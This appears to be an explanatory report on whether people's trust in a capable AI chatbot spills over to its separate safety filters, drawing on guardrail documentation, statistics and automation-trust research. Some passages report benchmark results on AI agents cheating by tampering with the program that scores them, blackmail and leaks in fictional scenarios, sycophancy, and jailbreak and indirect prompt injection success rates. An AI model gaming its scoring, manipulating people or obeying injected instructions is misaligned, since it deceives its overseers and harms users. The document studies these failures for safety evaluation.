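# How trust in an AI system's capabilities carries over to its safety components

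## The parts of an AI product and the meaning of trust in them

An AI product usually combines several programs. The main model does the product's work, such as writing text or code or answering customers. Developers add safety components around it to prevent harm. These include filters that check what users type or what the model writes, rules that keep a conversation on certain subjects, and monitors that search the records for trouble afterwards. Users see the main model's work in every exchange but see the safety components only rarely, mostly when one blocks something.

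People therefore judge the product largely by its main model, although they also depend on the other parts. A customer who gets a refund from a chatbot in a minute, in good German, may assume that the same chatbot keeps card numbers safe. That may be right, but a different company may have built the filter from a much smaller model and tested it only in English. This report is about whether confidence in a capable main model carries over to the safety components, and whether it does so more than the evidence justifies. Most of the vocabulary comes from researchers who have studied people's trust in autopilots, alarms and other automation since the 1970s.

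### One message through a chatbot

For example, a customer might tell an online shop's chatbot that a parcel never arrived, paste in a card number and ask for a refund.

The message goes first to an input filter. A filter is a classifier, a program that labels text as allowed or not, and it blocks or flags text that isn't allowed. Input filters look for content that doesn't belong in the application, content that breaks the developer's rules, and attempts to get around those rules, according to *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025). The paper came out of the Columbia Convening, a meeting of AI specialists that Mozilla and Columbia University held in November 2024. If the input filter finds nothing wrong, the main model writes a reply. The reply may be a refusal, since the model's maker has probably trained it to refuse certain requests. An output filter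 then checks the reply before the customer sees it.

A copy of the exchange goes into a log. The shop can run classifiers over the log later, with no customer waiting, to find what the live filters missed. François and colleagues point out that a classifier that missed something in live use will miss it again in the log, so they suggest a small, fast model for the live check and a larger, slower one for the log.

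The large cloud platforms sell this arrangement ready-made. According to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, the guardrail service on Amazon's cloud checks an incoming message against all the shop's policies in parallel, to save time. If the message breaches a policy, the service discards the main model's answer and sends the customer a preset notice. If not, it goes on to check the answer. The shop can write the notice itself, according to AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes a similar service on the Azure cloud, where a set of classifiers runs alongside the main model and checks both the prompt and the completion. By default, according to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, these classifiers block text of medium severity or higher and cover violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm,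 none of which includes a card number in a refund request.

The shop may rent the main model from one company and the filter from another. AWS lets its customers attach the same guardrail to any text or image model on its platform, or use the guardrail without a main model. The filter is therefore a separate product, with its own makers and record of errors. The shop's engineers are downstream developers, people who build a product on a model or filter that another organisation made. They choose the parts, set the thresholds and write the notices. A closed model used through its maker's interface usually comes with some filters, but engineers who use an open model have to assemble the filters themselves, from tools that often do not work together.

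The customer sees one chat window with the shop's logo on it.

### Filters, programmable guardrails and trained refusals

"Guardrail" is the loosest of these words. It covers any rule or check that developers put around the main model at run time, including filters. François and colleagues sort the available tools by how they work. Safeguard LLMs, such as Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma, are usually small language models trained to recognise particular harms or to compare a text with a written policy. Programmable guardrails, such as NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, let a developer write explicit rules about what the chatbot may discuss or what form an answer must take. The shop could use one to keep its chatbot from giving legal advice. The remaining tools don't use a large language model. They include programs that find and remove personal details, which would have the best chance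 of catching the card number.

The tools differ considerably in what they can process. In a 2025 comparison by François and colleagues, Llama Guard 3 handled eight languages and ShieldGemma only English. Prompt Guard, a detector for jailbreaks (messages that trick a model into breaking its rules), had 86 million parameters and could take in 512 tokens, or word fragments, at a time. A filter this small may protect a main model with thousands of times as many parameters, and users can't tell this from the chat window.

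Trained refusals are behaviour that the main model learns during training and carries out itself, without a separate program. François and colleagues leave refusal training out of their map of safety tools and count it among the alignment methods, most of which they do not regard as specific to safety. The shop can replace a filter without touching the main model, but it can change the refusals only by changing the model or its instructions. The model uses the same network to understand customers and to recognise requests it should refuse, so experience of one skill has at least some bearing on how far to trust the other. A separate filter does not share that network, so this link is missing.

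Customers cannot easily tell which part of the product caused a refusal, because many chatbots show a standard apology when a filter blocks something, and a trained refusal often reads much the same.

### Misses and false alarms

A filter can let a harmful item through, which is a miss, or block a harmless one, which is a false alarm. The invented counts below cover one day at the shop, in which 200 of the 10,000 messages are harmful.

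| | Filter blocks | Filter passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Harmless messages | 196 | 9,604 | 9,800 |

The miss rate is the share of harmful items that the filter lets through, here 40 out of 200, or 20%. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items that it blocks, 196 out of 9,800, or 2%. Kuamr, Birur and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, put the same definitions in symbols. Write π(y) = 1 if the guardrail accepts a text y and π(y) = 0 if it rejects it. Then

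miss rate = P(π(y) = 1 | y is harmful)

false-alarm rate = P(π(y) = 0 | y is harmless)

Each rate has its own denominator, and a single accuracy figure shows neither rate. The filter in the table gets 97.6% of messages right. A filter that never blocked anything would get 98% right, because only 2% of messages are harmful, but its miss rate would be 100%. Real filters can also be much better at handling harmless messages than at catching harmful ones. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2024 evaluation by Kolla and colleagues in which language models used as moderators dealt well with harmless content but caught as few as 43.1% of the violations.

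Many filters score each text for how harmful it seems and block whatever scores above a threshold. If the shop lowers the threshold, the filter misses fewer harmful texts but raises more false alarms, and raising the threshold has the opposite effect. Kumar and colleagues, who work for Enkrypt AI, which sells its own guardrails, hypothesise that any attempt to reduce misses must lead to fewer useful answers, more false alarms or longer delays. This follows almost mathematically for a single classifier with a movable threshold, but it seems too strong as a claim about all guardrails, since a better classifier can make fewer errors of both kinds.

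### Trust, reliance and how well they fit

Trust here means a person's expectation that a system or part will do its job when they depend on it. This simplifies the definition in *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See that later work draws on heavily. They add that trust only matters where there is uncertainty and the person stands to lose something. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a system or part without checking it.

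Trust and reliance often go together, but not always. A support manager at the shop may have serious doubts about the output filter and still rely on it because nobody has time to read every reply. Another may trust the filter but keep reading the replies because company policy requires it. Lee and See insist on separating trust from reliance for this reason. Workload, time pressure and self-confidence all affect what people do with automation, so a researcher who sees only the behaviour may mistake the effects of a heavy workload for trust. A questionnaire about trust, on the other hand, doesn't show whether anybody stopped checking.

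Lee and See distinguish three bases of trust in automation, which are performance (what the automation does and how reliably), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). They note that people infer one from another, for example a sound mechanism from good performance. The shop's customer has plenty of evidence about the main model's performance but almost none about the filter's performance, process or purpose. The downstream developer could find out all three.

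Lee and See also offer terms for how well trust fits the facts.

Calibration is how closely someone's trust in a thing matches its reliability. If the filter stops 80% of harmful messages and the manager believes it stops nearly all of them, the manager overtrusts it. If the manager thinks the filter is useless, the manager distrusts it and is just as badly calibrated.

Resolution is how much a person's trust changes when a system's capability changes. Suppose the shop replaces its filter, which misses 20% of harmful messages, with one that misses 2%. A manager whose trust hardly changes has poor resolution. Someone with poor resolution can still be right on average by trusting every filter a moderate amount.

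Specificity is the degree to which trust attaches to a particular part or occasion rather than to the whole system. Lee and See divide it into functional specificity, which concerns parts, and temporal specificity, which concerns occasions. A manager with high functional specificity trusts the main model to look up orders and the filter to stop threats, but reserves judgement on whether any part blocks card numbers. One with low functional specificity has a single opinion of "the chatbot", which is system-wide trust. With temporal specificity, the manager's trust in the filter should drop when customers start writing in a language the filter's makers never tested, and recover when they switch back. As a real example of behaviour varying by language, François and colleagues mention that Perspective API, a widely used Google classifier for abusive comments, appeared to block more content in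 German than in other languages, which developers could discover only by running their own tests.

Functional specificity, the degree to which a person's trust distinguishes between a system's parts, matters most for the safety components of an AI product. A person can be well calibrated about how far to trust a chatbot as a whole, since it answers most questions correctly and harms almost nobody, and still be badly wrong about how far to trust its safety filter.

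Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 review of the field introduced two terms for the results of poor calibration, misuse and disuse. Misuse is relying on automation too much. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did this when a faulty navigation system took them off course for 24 hours and they failed to step in before the ship ran aground. Disuse is neglecting automation that could help, often because of false alarms. Parasuraman and Riley blame designers who set the balance between false alarms and missed detections without considering how rare the dangerous condition is. In the table, the filter blocks only 2% of harmless messages, but harmful messages are so rare that these false alarms make up 196 of its 356 blocks, more than half.

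### Responses to alarms and to silence

People respond to both a warning device's alarms and its silence. In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004), Meyer called the response to an alarm "compliance" and the response to silence "reliance". Reliance in the general sense means acting without checking, which is broader than Meyer's use, so "response to silence" is the safer phrase here.

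The two responses should depend on different facts. Whether to act on an alarm should depend on how often alarms are right. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (2012), call this the positive predictive value, the probability that there is a real problem given an alarm. For the shop's filter it is 160 out of 356, or 45%. Whether to relax when the device is silent should depend on the negative predictive value, the probability that there is no problem given no alarm. For the filter this is 9,604 out of 9,644, or 99.6%, but it is high largely because 98% of all the messages were harmless.

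People mix the two up, at least in the laboratory. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, had 32 students keep a drifting target centred with a joystick while watching a difficult gauge for failures. Some had no help with the gauge. The others had an automatic alarm that, over 80 trials, either made no errors, raised 32 false alarms, or missed 32 of the 40 failures. The researchers told them in advance which kind of error to expect. The false-alarm version never missed a failure, so its silence was perfectly reliable. Yet even while it was silent, students with this version steered worse than those with the perfect alarm, which suggests that they kept glancing at the gauge. False alarms damaged responses to both alarms and silence, while misses affected only responses to silence. But the students may have had a sensible reason to watch the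 gauge early. An alarm sounded in 72 of the 80 trials and was wrong in 32 of them, so watching could have helped them judge the alarm that was probably coming.

Wiczorek and colleagues' own experiment is less open to that objection. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred images, and before each image a red or green cue predicted whether the digit was there. In two of the groups, the green cue, meaning no threat, was right 90% of the time. The group whose red cue was right 95% of the time used the green cue, but the group whose red cue was right only 75% of the time ignored it. The other two groups differed only in how accurate the green cue was, and they responded to the red cue in the same way.

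These studies were small and used students and simple cues, and the students tended to trust too little. In the second experiment they would have scored better by just obeying the cue. The results still bear on AI products because the students' experience of one function affected their trust in another, even with a single device and feedback after every trial. Their trust lacked functional specificity in conditions that were about as easy as possible.

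When a chatbot's filter blocks a message, the customer has no decision to make because the filter has already acted. Only staff who review flagged messages can comply with the filter or overrule it. When the filter blocks nothing, customers see an ordinary reply. Those who assume the reply is harmless because it appeared on the screen are relying on the filter, and doing so instead of checking is one form of automation bias. Customers also lack the feedback that the students had, because a reply the filter should have blocked looks like any other.

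### The argument in four premises

A trust spillover is a change in trust in one part that comes from experience of, or information about, another. In the experiments above it ran downwards, from bad alarms to good silence. The concern about AI products is that it runs upwards, from an impressive main model to safety components that nobody in the conversation has seen at work. Such a spillover is unwarranted so far as it exceeds what the main model's record reveals about the other parts. The claim that people who find the main model capable overtrust its safety components, and go on doing so, rests on four premises:

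1. People carry trust across parts. Good experience of the chatbot's answers raises their trust in its filters. If most people judged each part by its own record, the argument would stop here.

2. They read competence as safety. The main model shows that it can do difficult things, and people take this as a sign that the product will not do harmful ones. Without this step it is hard to see why skill at answering questions should raise trust in a part that exists to block some of the answers.

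3. The inference exceeds its evidence. Some spillover is reasonable, since a company that builds one part well may take care over the others. The premise is that trust rises by more than this justifies, and to test it one needs to know how closely the quality of the parts really goes together.

4. Testing and documentation do not correct it. A downstream developer could measure the filter's miss rate on the shop's own messages, or look it up in a model card or system card, the documents in which developers report tests and limits. The premise is that developers mostly do not run such tests, or that the documents lack the figures they would need.

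## When one part's performance is evidence about another's

The third premise is that people's trust in the filter rises by more than the main model's record warrants. The warranted increase depends on how strongly the quality of main models and filters is correlated across products, and a small statistical model makes this precise.

### A model of the inference

Suppose someone graded the main model and the filter of every chatbot on the market, then scaled both sets of grades to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. On each scale, roughly two thirds of products would score between −1 and 1, and about 2% would score above 2. Let ρ be the correlation between the two grades. If ρ is 1, the grades always match. If ρ is 0, the main model's grade carries no information about the filter's, and if ρ is negative, better main models tend to come with worse filters.

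Assuming that the grades follow the usual bell-shaped distribution, a main model that scores z warrants expecting

filter grade = ρz

Since ρ is normally below 1, this is closer to the average than z is. Similarly, very tall parents tend to have children who are tall, but not as tall as they are.

People may give the inference some other weight, s, and expect a filter that scores sz. They then over-infer by

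sz − ρz = (s − ρ)z

Suppose a chatbot's main model scores 2 and ρ is 0.3. A customer should then expect the filter to score 0.6. A customer with s = 1 expects it to score 2, which is 1.4 too high. The formula also covers undertrust, since a customer with s = 0.1 expects 0.2, which is 0.4 too low. The error grows with z, so customers with the same s make the largest errors about the most impressive products.

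Even the warranted figure of 0.6 is only an average. Filters that come with a main model this good have a variance of 1 − ρ² = 0.91 around that average, so they vary almost as widely as filters in general. This excellent chatbot has about a 26% chance of having a below-average filter, and only about a 7% chance of having one that scores 2 or more.

The grades are relative, so if most filters are poor, a filter somewhat above average may still miss a great deal. A customer can give the inference the right weight and still overtrust the filter by overestimating the average filter. The value of ρ also depends on which products are compared. It is probably lower among the few leading chatbots that a shop would consider than across the whole market, because their main models differ less from one another.

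### What a direct test adds

The shop's engineers don't have to infer the filter's quality, because they can test it. Let x be the result of a test, equal to the filter's true grade plus a random error with variance τ², which shrinks as the number of test messages grows. The best estimate is then a weighted average of the inference and the test:

best estimate = (ρzτ² + (1 − ρ²)x) / (τ² + 1 − ρ²)

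The estimate inferred from the main model's performance, ρz, has weight τ², so it counts for more when the filter's test is noisy. The test result has weight 1 − ρ², so it counts for more when the main model's performance is weak evidence about the filter.

Suppose the impressive chatbot's filter does badly, with x = −1, on a test with τ² = 0.25. The numerator is 0.6 × 0.25 − 0.91 = −0.76 and the denominator is 1.16, so the estimate is about −0.66. The test gets 78% of the weight even though it is fairly crude, with a typical error of half a standard deviation. Other values of ρ give these results, again with z = 2.

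| ρ | Warranted expectation before the test | Over-inference if s = 1 | Best estimate after the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | −0.8 | 2.8 | −0.95 |
| 0 | 0 | 2.0 | −0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.8 | −0.76 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.4 | −0.66 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.6 | −0.21 |

The values in the last column barely change between ρ = 0 and ρ = 0.3, so engineers who run even a modest test don't need to know much about ρ unless it is high.

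A test does less to correct people who over-infer when they are more confident in their estimate. Engineers who expect a filter to be at 2, but are appropriately uncertain, would move to −0.35 after the bad result, and their error would shrink from 1.4 to 0.3. Engineers who believe that ρ is 0.9 would expect 1.8 with much more confidence, and after the same result they would still put the filter above average, at 0.59. Those who think the filter must be exactly as good as the main model have no reason to test it. So the fourth premise, that testing does not correct the inference, follows partly from the third.

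All this assumes that the test measures the right thing. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, give an example of a score that doesn't. The R-Judge benchmark asks a model whether stored records of AI agents' actions are unsafe. Its headline score gives no direct credit for recognising harmless records, and slightly more than half of the records are unsafe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models in the paper's comparison. A filter that blocked every message would also score fairly well by that measure.

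### Reasons to expect a high or a low correlation

The obvious argument for a high ρ is that the same company often makes both parts. A company with plenty of money, good engineers and a habit of careful testing can use them on the filter as well as the main model. If both parts are trained on the same text, they will probably handle the same languages and slang. The argument is strongest when developers make the filter by training a copy or a smaller version of the main model to label text, because the filter then inherits much of the main model's ability to understand messages.

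There are also good reasons to expect a low ρ. Developers train a main model to give useful answers and a filter to separate allowed text from forbidden text, and success at the first doesn't require success at the second. The filter needs labelled examples of harm, which may be scarce even in a language with plenty of ordinary text. A company may also spend its money on the part customers notice. And if the shop rents its main model and its filter from different companies, their performance has few shared causes beyond the shop's own skill at choosing suppliers.

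The clearest cases arise when the parts are updated at different times. Suppose the shop replaces its main model with a much better one in March and leaves the filter alone. In April, customers find the chatbot more impressive, and some of them trust its safety more. But the filter is the same program as before, so the upgrade gives them no reason to trust it more, whatever the value of ρ across the market. If anything, they should trust it slightly less, because nobody has yet seen how well the old filter works on the new model's replies.

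Engineers usually know which of these situations applies, but customers do not. If a customer thinks the shop's filter is equally likely to have come from the main model (ρ = 0.7) or an unrelated supplier (ρ = 0.1), they should use the average, 0.4.

### Errors that the main model and the filter share

Building the filter from the main model has a drawback that ρ does not capture. A filter adds protection only on harmful requests that the main model would fail to refuse, and a filter that resembles the main model may do worst on those requests.

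Suppose the main model goes along with 10% of harmful requests, and the input filter misses 20% of them. Write p₁ and p₂ for these two rates, and r for the correlation between the two kinds of failure from one request to the next. This is a different quantity from ρ, which compares quality from one product to the next. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for the share of cases in which both fail:

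both fail = p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁))√(p₂(1 − p₂))

If the failures are independent, r is 0 and both parts fail on 2% of harmful requests. The filter then stops 80% of the harmful requests that the main model would have complied with, which matches its own score. If r is 0.25, both fail on 5%, and the filter stops only half of them. At worst, the filter misses every request that the main model gets wrong, so both fail on 10% and the filter adds no protection, though it would still catch 80% of a test set of harmful requests.

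Gorbett and colleagues measured the value of 0.25 themselves, by having 15 openly available models, with between 1.7 billion and 405 billion parameters, judge the same true and false claims from five datasets. It is the average correlation between two models' errors, after correcting for the models' tendency to answer "yes". The researchers also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity instead of its answers. The probes made fewer errors, but their errors overlapped at least as much, and a second probe gave a different answer on only about two fifths of the better probe's mistakes.

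These models were judging facts, and none was a safety filter. A filter trained on thousands of labelled threats may well make different mistakes from a general model. But Gorbett and colleagues chose the simplest case, in which two models judge the same fixed claims, and they suspect that errors overlap more when one model checks text that another has written. Attackers also make the problem worse, because they can keep rewording a request until it gets past both parts.

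Choosing a filter from a different model family did surprisingly little to prevent shared errors. With one kind of probe, errors were less correlated in pairs from different families than in pairs from the same family (0.26 against 0.36), but the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower (8.9% against 9.8%). With the other kind of probe, that share was slightly higher for pairs from different families (8.9% against 8.4%). Each model's accuracy mattered more than the difference between families, so an engineer would probably do better to choose the more accurate filter than the less related one.

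Work on ordinary test questions also suggests that shared errors are widespread. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models on one multiple-choice leaderboard and 349 on another. On the first, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with one third by chance. Agreement was higher between models from the same company and between more accurate models, even after accounting for who made them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that models' mistakes become more similar as their capability rises. This is indirect evidence about filters, because how often two models choose the same wrong answer differs from how often both are wrong at once. More directly, when Kim and colleagues used one model to mark the answers of others, it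 overrated models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company, because it accepted mistakes that it would have made too.

The facts that justify a high ρ, such as a shared maker and base model, tend to raise r as well. A customer may correctly infer from a good main model that the filter scores well, but still overestimate how much protection the filter adds.

### Measured correlations between capability and safety

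To estimate ρ directly, researchers would need grades for both the main model and its separate filter in many products. The available studies address a related question, whether more capable models are themselves safer.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, made the first large comparison of this kind. They combined the results of 12 capability tests into one score for each of 26 chat models, then correlated this score with the models' results on safety benchmarks. The title refers to presenting gains in capability as gains in safety, which is easy to do when a safety benchmark mostly measures capability. This was true of some benchmarks. The correlation was 0.82 for a test of recognising ethical norms and 0.81 for a test of avoiding common misconceptions, about as high as the correlation between the mathematics sections of the two main American college entrance exams. But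 more capable models more often repeated the user's preferred answer (sycophancy), and three tests of social bias correlated only weakly with capability. Ren and colleagues suggest that results on tests of ethical knowledge tend to follow capability while results on tests of behaviour may not, but they warn against relying on this distinction without measuring the correlation.

Those models are now old, but later studies have found a similar spread. Wang and colleagues tested up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. *PropensityBench* (2025) compared how prone models were to unsafe actions with their ratings on LMArena, a public leaderboard based on users' preferences. In the table below, a positive number means that more capable models did better on the safety measure.

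| Study | Safety measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | Recognising ethical norms | 0.82 |
| Ren and colleagues | Avoiding sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Wang and colleagues | Telling unsafe records from harmless ones | 0.71 |
| Wang and colleagues | Recognising harmless records as harmless | 0.16 |
| Wang and colleagues | Avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios | −0.44 |
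| *PropensityBench* | Avoiding unsafe actions as an agent | 0.10 |

The 0.71 figure is the most relevant to filters, because labelling records as safe or unsafe is close to a filter's job. It suggests that a more capable model would make a better filter, mainly by catching more unsafe content, since the correlation for harmless records is weak. But it concerns the capability of the model that does the labelling, so a customer impressed by the main model can use it only if the filter is that model or a closely related one. The figure doesn't apply if the shop's filter is a small model from another company.

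Most of the newer results on behaviour are near zero or mixed. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) found that the most capable models often had lower safety scores on biological hazards. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a benchmark about human rights in everyday life, allows comparisons between models from the same company. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 lower on safety. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.61 points higher than Gemini 3 Flash on capability but only 0.11 higher on safety.

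*LPS-Bench* (2026) is an exception. It tests agents that operate a computer through long tasks, and models that followed instructions better were generally safer, most clearly among proprietary models. One reason may be that *LPS-Bench* leaves out runs in which the agent failed to carry out the task. In tests that count those runs, a weak model can look safe because it is incompetent. On a test of harmful multi-step tasks, Wang and colleagues rated models safer the less of the task they completed, whether or not they refused. The small Llama 3.1 8B came out safest of 18 models, but it recognised only 4% of the harmless records as harmless, the worst result in the group.

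That contrast is a problem for the single-ρ model, which treats a filter's quality as one number. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed the results of 134 models on eight safety benchmarks and needed three abilities to explain them. One was strictness in refusing. Stricter models tended to do better on tests of harmful requests and worse on a test of wrongly refusing harmless ones, which is the same trade-off between misses and false alarms that filters face. A second ability, which included avoiding misconceptions, was almost unrelated to strictness. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examined 56 benchmarks and found that tests of the same capability ranked models consistently, while tests that claimed to measure the same safety property often did not. There is probably a different ρ for each thing a filter is supposed to stop.

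A further difficulty is that a single correlation from a handful of models is weak evidence. Wang and colleagues at first found a strong negative correlation of −0.64 between two safety scores, using seven models. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew seven models at random from the 18, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in one direction or the other.

Pooling results across models and languages can mislead as well. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested ten models in ten languages and found that attacks succeeded less often where a model's general knowledge score was higher, with a correlation of −0.47. After removing each model's and each language's average, the correlation was −0.03. So an unusually high knowledge score in a particular language did not predict that the model would be unusually safe in that language. A chatbot's fluent German is poor evidence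 that its safety training works in German, even when the same network is responsible for both.

Capability and safety should be most closely linked when they share a network. If the link is this unreliable within one model, it is unlikely to be strong between a main model and a separate filter, unless the filter derives from the main model. A ρ of 0.3 therefore looks like a fairly generous estimate for filters from other sources, and anyone whose s is much higher infers too much. We can learn how large s is only from studies of people, such as Myers and Everett's experiments on how people read capability as a sign of safety.

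### Cheating rates and the name of the developer

The company's name might still be good evidence where capability is not. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by Gray Swan, which tests AI security, offers a recent check. One of its benchmarks measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores them. For each of 20 models, it gives the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The benchmark measures how main models behave, not how well filters work, so it bears on ρ only by analogy.

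*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Flash cheated almost eight times as often as Neon. The two models belong to different generations, which may account for much of the gap, but a customer who relied on Google's name could not have told them apart. Even within the newer generation, Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated in 18.6% of runs, more than twice as often as Neon.

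The company's name was some evidence of how much a model would cheat, since OpenAI and Anthropic made all seven of the models that cheated least. But small differences in the ranking mean little. For Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%, the margin of error ran from 1.2% to 7.8%, according to Faisal.

Gray Swan also measures how often a single jailbreak attempt gets a model to help with chemical weapons, which is closer to what filters are meant to prevent. The rate was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon, the same ranking as for cheating, though we can't tell from one figure per model whether a trained refusal or a filter failed. The ranking changed for indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. Faisal reported that Google's newest models were among the most resistant to it. A buyer who relied on the cheating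 rates would have wrongly expected them to be weak against this attack.

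## Trust in a system as a whole and trust in its separate parts

The first premise is that many people don't judge a system's main model and its filters separately. A weak link between the quality of main models and the quality of filters does no harm to people who do. Most of the evidence for this premise comes from aviation psychology. Since 2009, Stephen Rice and various co-authors have given people several automated aids, made one unreliable, and measured how this affected their trust in the others.

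### What the two hypotheses predict

Suppose a pilot watches two gauges, each with a program, or aid, that reads it and warns when something is wrong. One aid is right 100% of the time and the other 70%. A pilot with component-specific trust judges each aid by its own record, believing the good aid and double-checking the poor one. A pilot with system-wide trust treats the two as one unit with a single level of reliability, presumably about 85%, and so checks the good aid too much and the poor aid too little.

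Most people probably fall somewhere in between. If w is the weight that a person gives to the system as a whole, a simple version is

trust in an aid = (1 − w) × its own reliability + w × average reliability of all the aids

Trust is fully component-specific at w = 0 and fully system-wide at w = 1. The table shows the errors at w = 1 when one aid is 70% reliable and the rest are perfect.

| Number of aids | Average reliability | Trust lost by each perfect aid | Trust gained by the 70% aid |
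|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85% | 15 points | 15 points |
| 4 | 92.5% | 7.5 points | 22.5 points |
| 8 | 96.25% | 3.75 points | 26.25 points |

When people simply average their trust across several good aids and one poor one, each additional good aid reduces the trust that the other good aids lose and increases the trust that the poor one gains. This gain is the concern with AI products, because people may trust a doubtful filter more when the rest of the product is excellent. Researchers have mostly measured the good aids' loss. Measuring the poor aid's gain requires a control group whose aids are all poor, which is much rarer than the all-good control group needed to measure the loss.

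### Gauges, drones and one unreliable aid

In *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (2009), Keller and Rice had 36 people simulate a drone flight by tracking a moving target while watching two gauges, each with an aid of different reliability. Participants seemed to combine their experience of both aids into one judgment of the system's reliability rather than judge each aid independently. In Keller and Rice's 2010 publication on the same task, the aids were 100%, 85% or 75% reliable, according to *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* (Rice, Winter and colleagues, 2016). Participants could accept or ignore an aid's advice. But the sample was small and came from one university, and with only two gauges, the unreliable aid made up half the system.

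Rice and Geels (2010) therefore used four gauges, with three perfect aids and one imperfect one. They dropped the flying task, and their faulty aid missed problems instead of raising false alarms. Rice and colleagues report that the effect appeared again. Winter, Rice and Reid report in *Using System-wide Trust Theory to Analyze Passenger Loss of Trust* that it appeared even when participants had accurate and detailed information about each aid's reliability. Geels, Rice and colleagues (2011) found a similar result in *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, using four gauges and aids that were either 70% or 100% reliable. Information and feedback improved people's overall performance, but how often they agreed with each aid still largely followed the system-wide pattern.

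That result is hard to defend as reasonable inference, because a participant who already knows that an aid is perfect learns nothing about it from the failures of a neighbouring aid. A passenger who knows nothing about a plane's flaps, by contrast, may learn something about them from a fault elsewhere on the plane. But rates of agreement measure reliance rather than trust, and someone with four gauges to watch may follow one rule for all of them to save effort, even while knowing which aid is the bad one.

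In *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice (2013) tested a system of eight gauges in which one aid was 70% reliable and the other seven were perfect. The faulty aid either raised false alarms or missed problems. Both kinds of error worsened people's use of the perfect aids. False alarms did more damage, both to how people responded to alarms and to how they responded when the aids were silent. Geels-Blair, Rice and Schwark reported the same pattern in a journal article that year.

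Under plain averaging, each perfect aid in this experiment would lose less than four points, which would be difficult to detect. The researchers did detect a loss, which suggests that people give failures more than their proportional weight. This extra weight makes distrust spread more strongly than the table predicts. It also means the poor aid gains less trust from the perfect aids, because its own failures count for more in the overall impression.

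Rice is an author of all these gauge experiments, so results from other laboratories are valuable. In Jackson's (2026) master's thesis at Old Dominion University, *Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment*, people monitored two drones heading to their goals while also managing an automated collision-avoidance aid. One drone was perfectly reliable. The other was either 60% or 90% reliable, and its errors were either false alarms or misses. People trusted and used the perfect drone less when the other drone was 60% reliable. Lopez, Watkins and Pak (2022), in *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, report that several other teams have also found a "pull-down" effect in tasks where drones help people identify targets.

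### Passengers who hear about one failure

Airline passengers resemble a chatbot's customers more closely than people who watch gauges do, because passengers don't build up a record of how each aid performs. Winter and colleagues asked 98 Europeans to imagine a four-hour flight. In one version, the oxygen masks drop by mistake and the pilot explains that the automation failed and there is no emergency. In the other, nothing goes wrong. Participants then rated their trust in the automation behind the masks, the autopilot, the flaps, the landing gear and the seats' video screens, from −3 to +3. Those who read about the failure gave lower ratings overall, and in most cases trust in the other devices fell nearly as much as trust in the masks.

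Rice and colleagues repeated this with 94 Americans, and then with 120 Americans who imagined a rental car whose low-fuel light comes on when the tank is almost full. This second group rated the light, the cruise control, the backup camera, the power steering and the antilock brakes. In *Does a SWT Reverse Contagion Effect Exist from Humans to Automation?*, Mehta, Chauhan and colleagues (2019) replaced the faulty device with a person who makes a mistake. They asked 400 people in the United States and India to imagine a pilot who accidentally lets the plane descend and then admits it. The participants rated five people, including the pilot and the airline's chief executive, and the same five devices on the plane.

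The table gives effect sizes as partial eta squared, the share of the variation in ratings associated with a factor after excluding variation associated with the other factors. By convention, 0.01 is small, 0.06 medium and 0.14 large.

| Study | What failed | Effect of the failure on trust | How far that effect varied between the things rated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter and colleagues | Oxygen masks | 0.09 | 0.02 |
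| Rice and colleagues | Oxygen masks | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Rice and colleagues | Low-fuel light | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Mehta and colleagues | The pilot | 0.21 | 0.06 |

These figures need careful interpretation because they include ratings of the device that failed. In the two American experiments by Rice and colleagues, the loss of trust varied greatly between devices, probably because trust in the faulty device fell far more than trust in the others. Much of the 0.37 and the 0.33 may be ordinary distrust of a broken device. The European figure is smaller, but the loss there was fairly even across devices, which is closer to what system-wide trust predicts.

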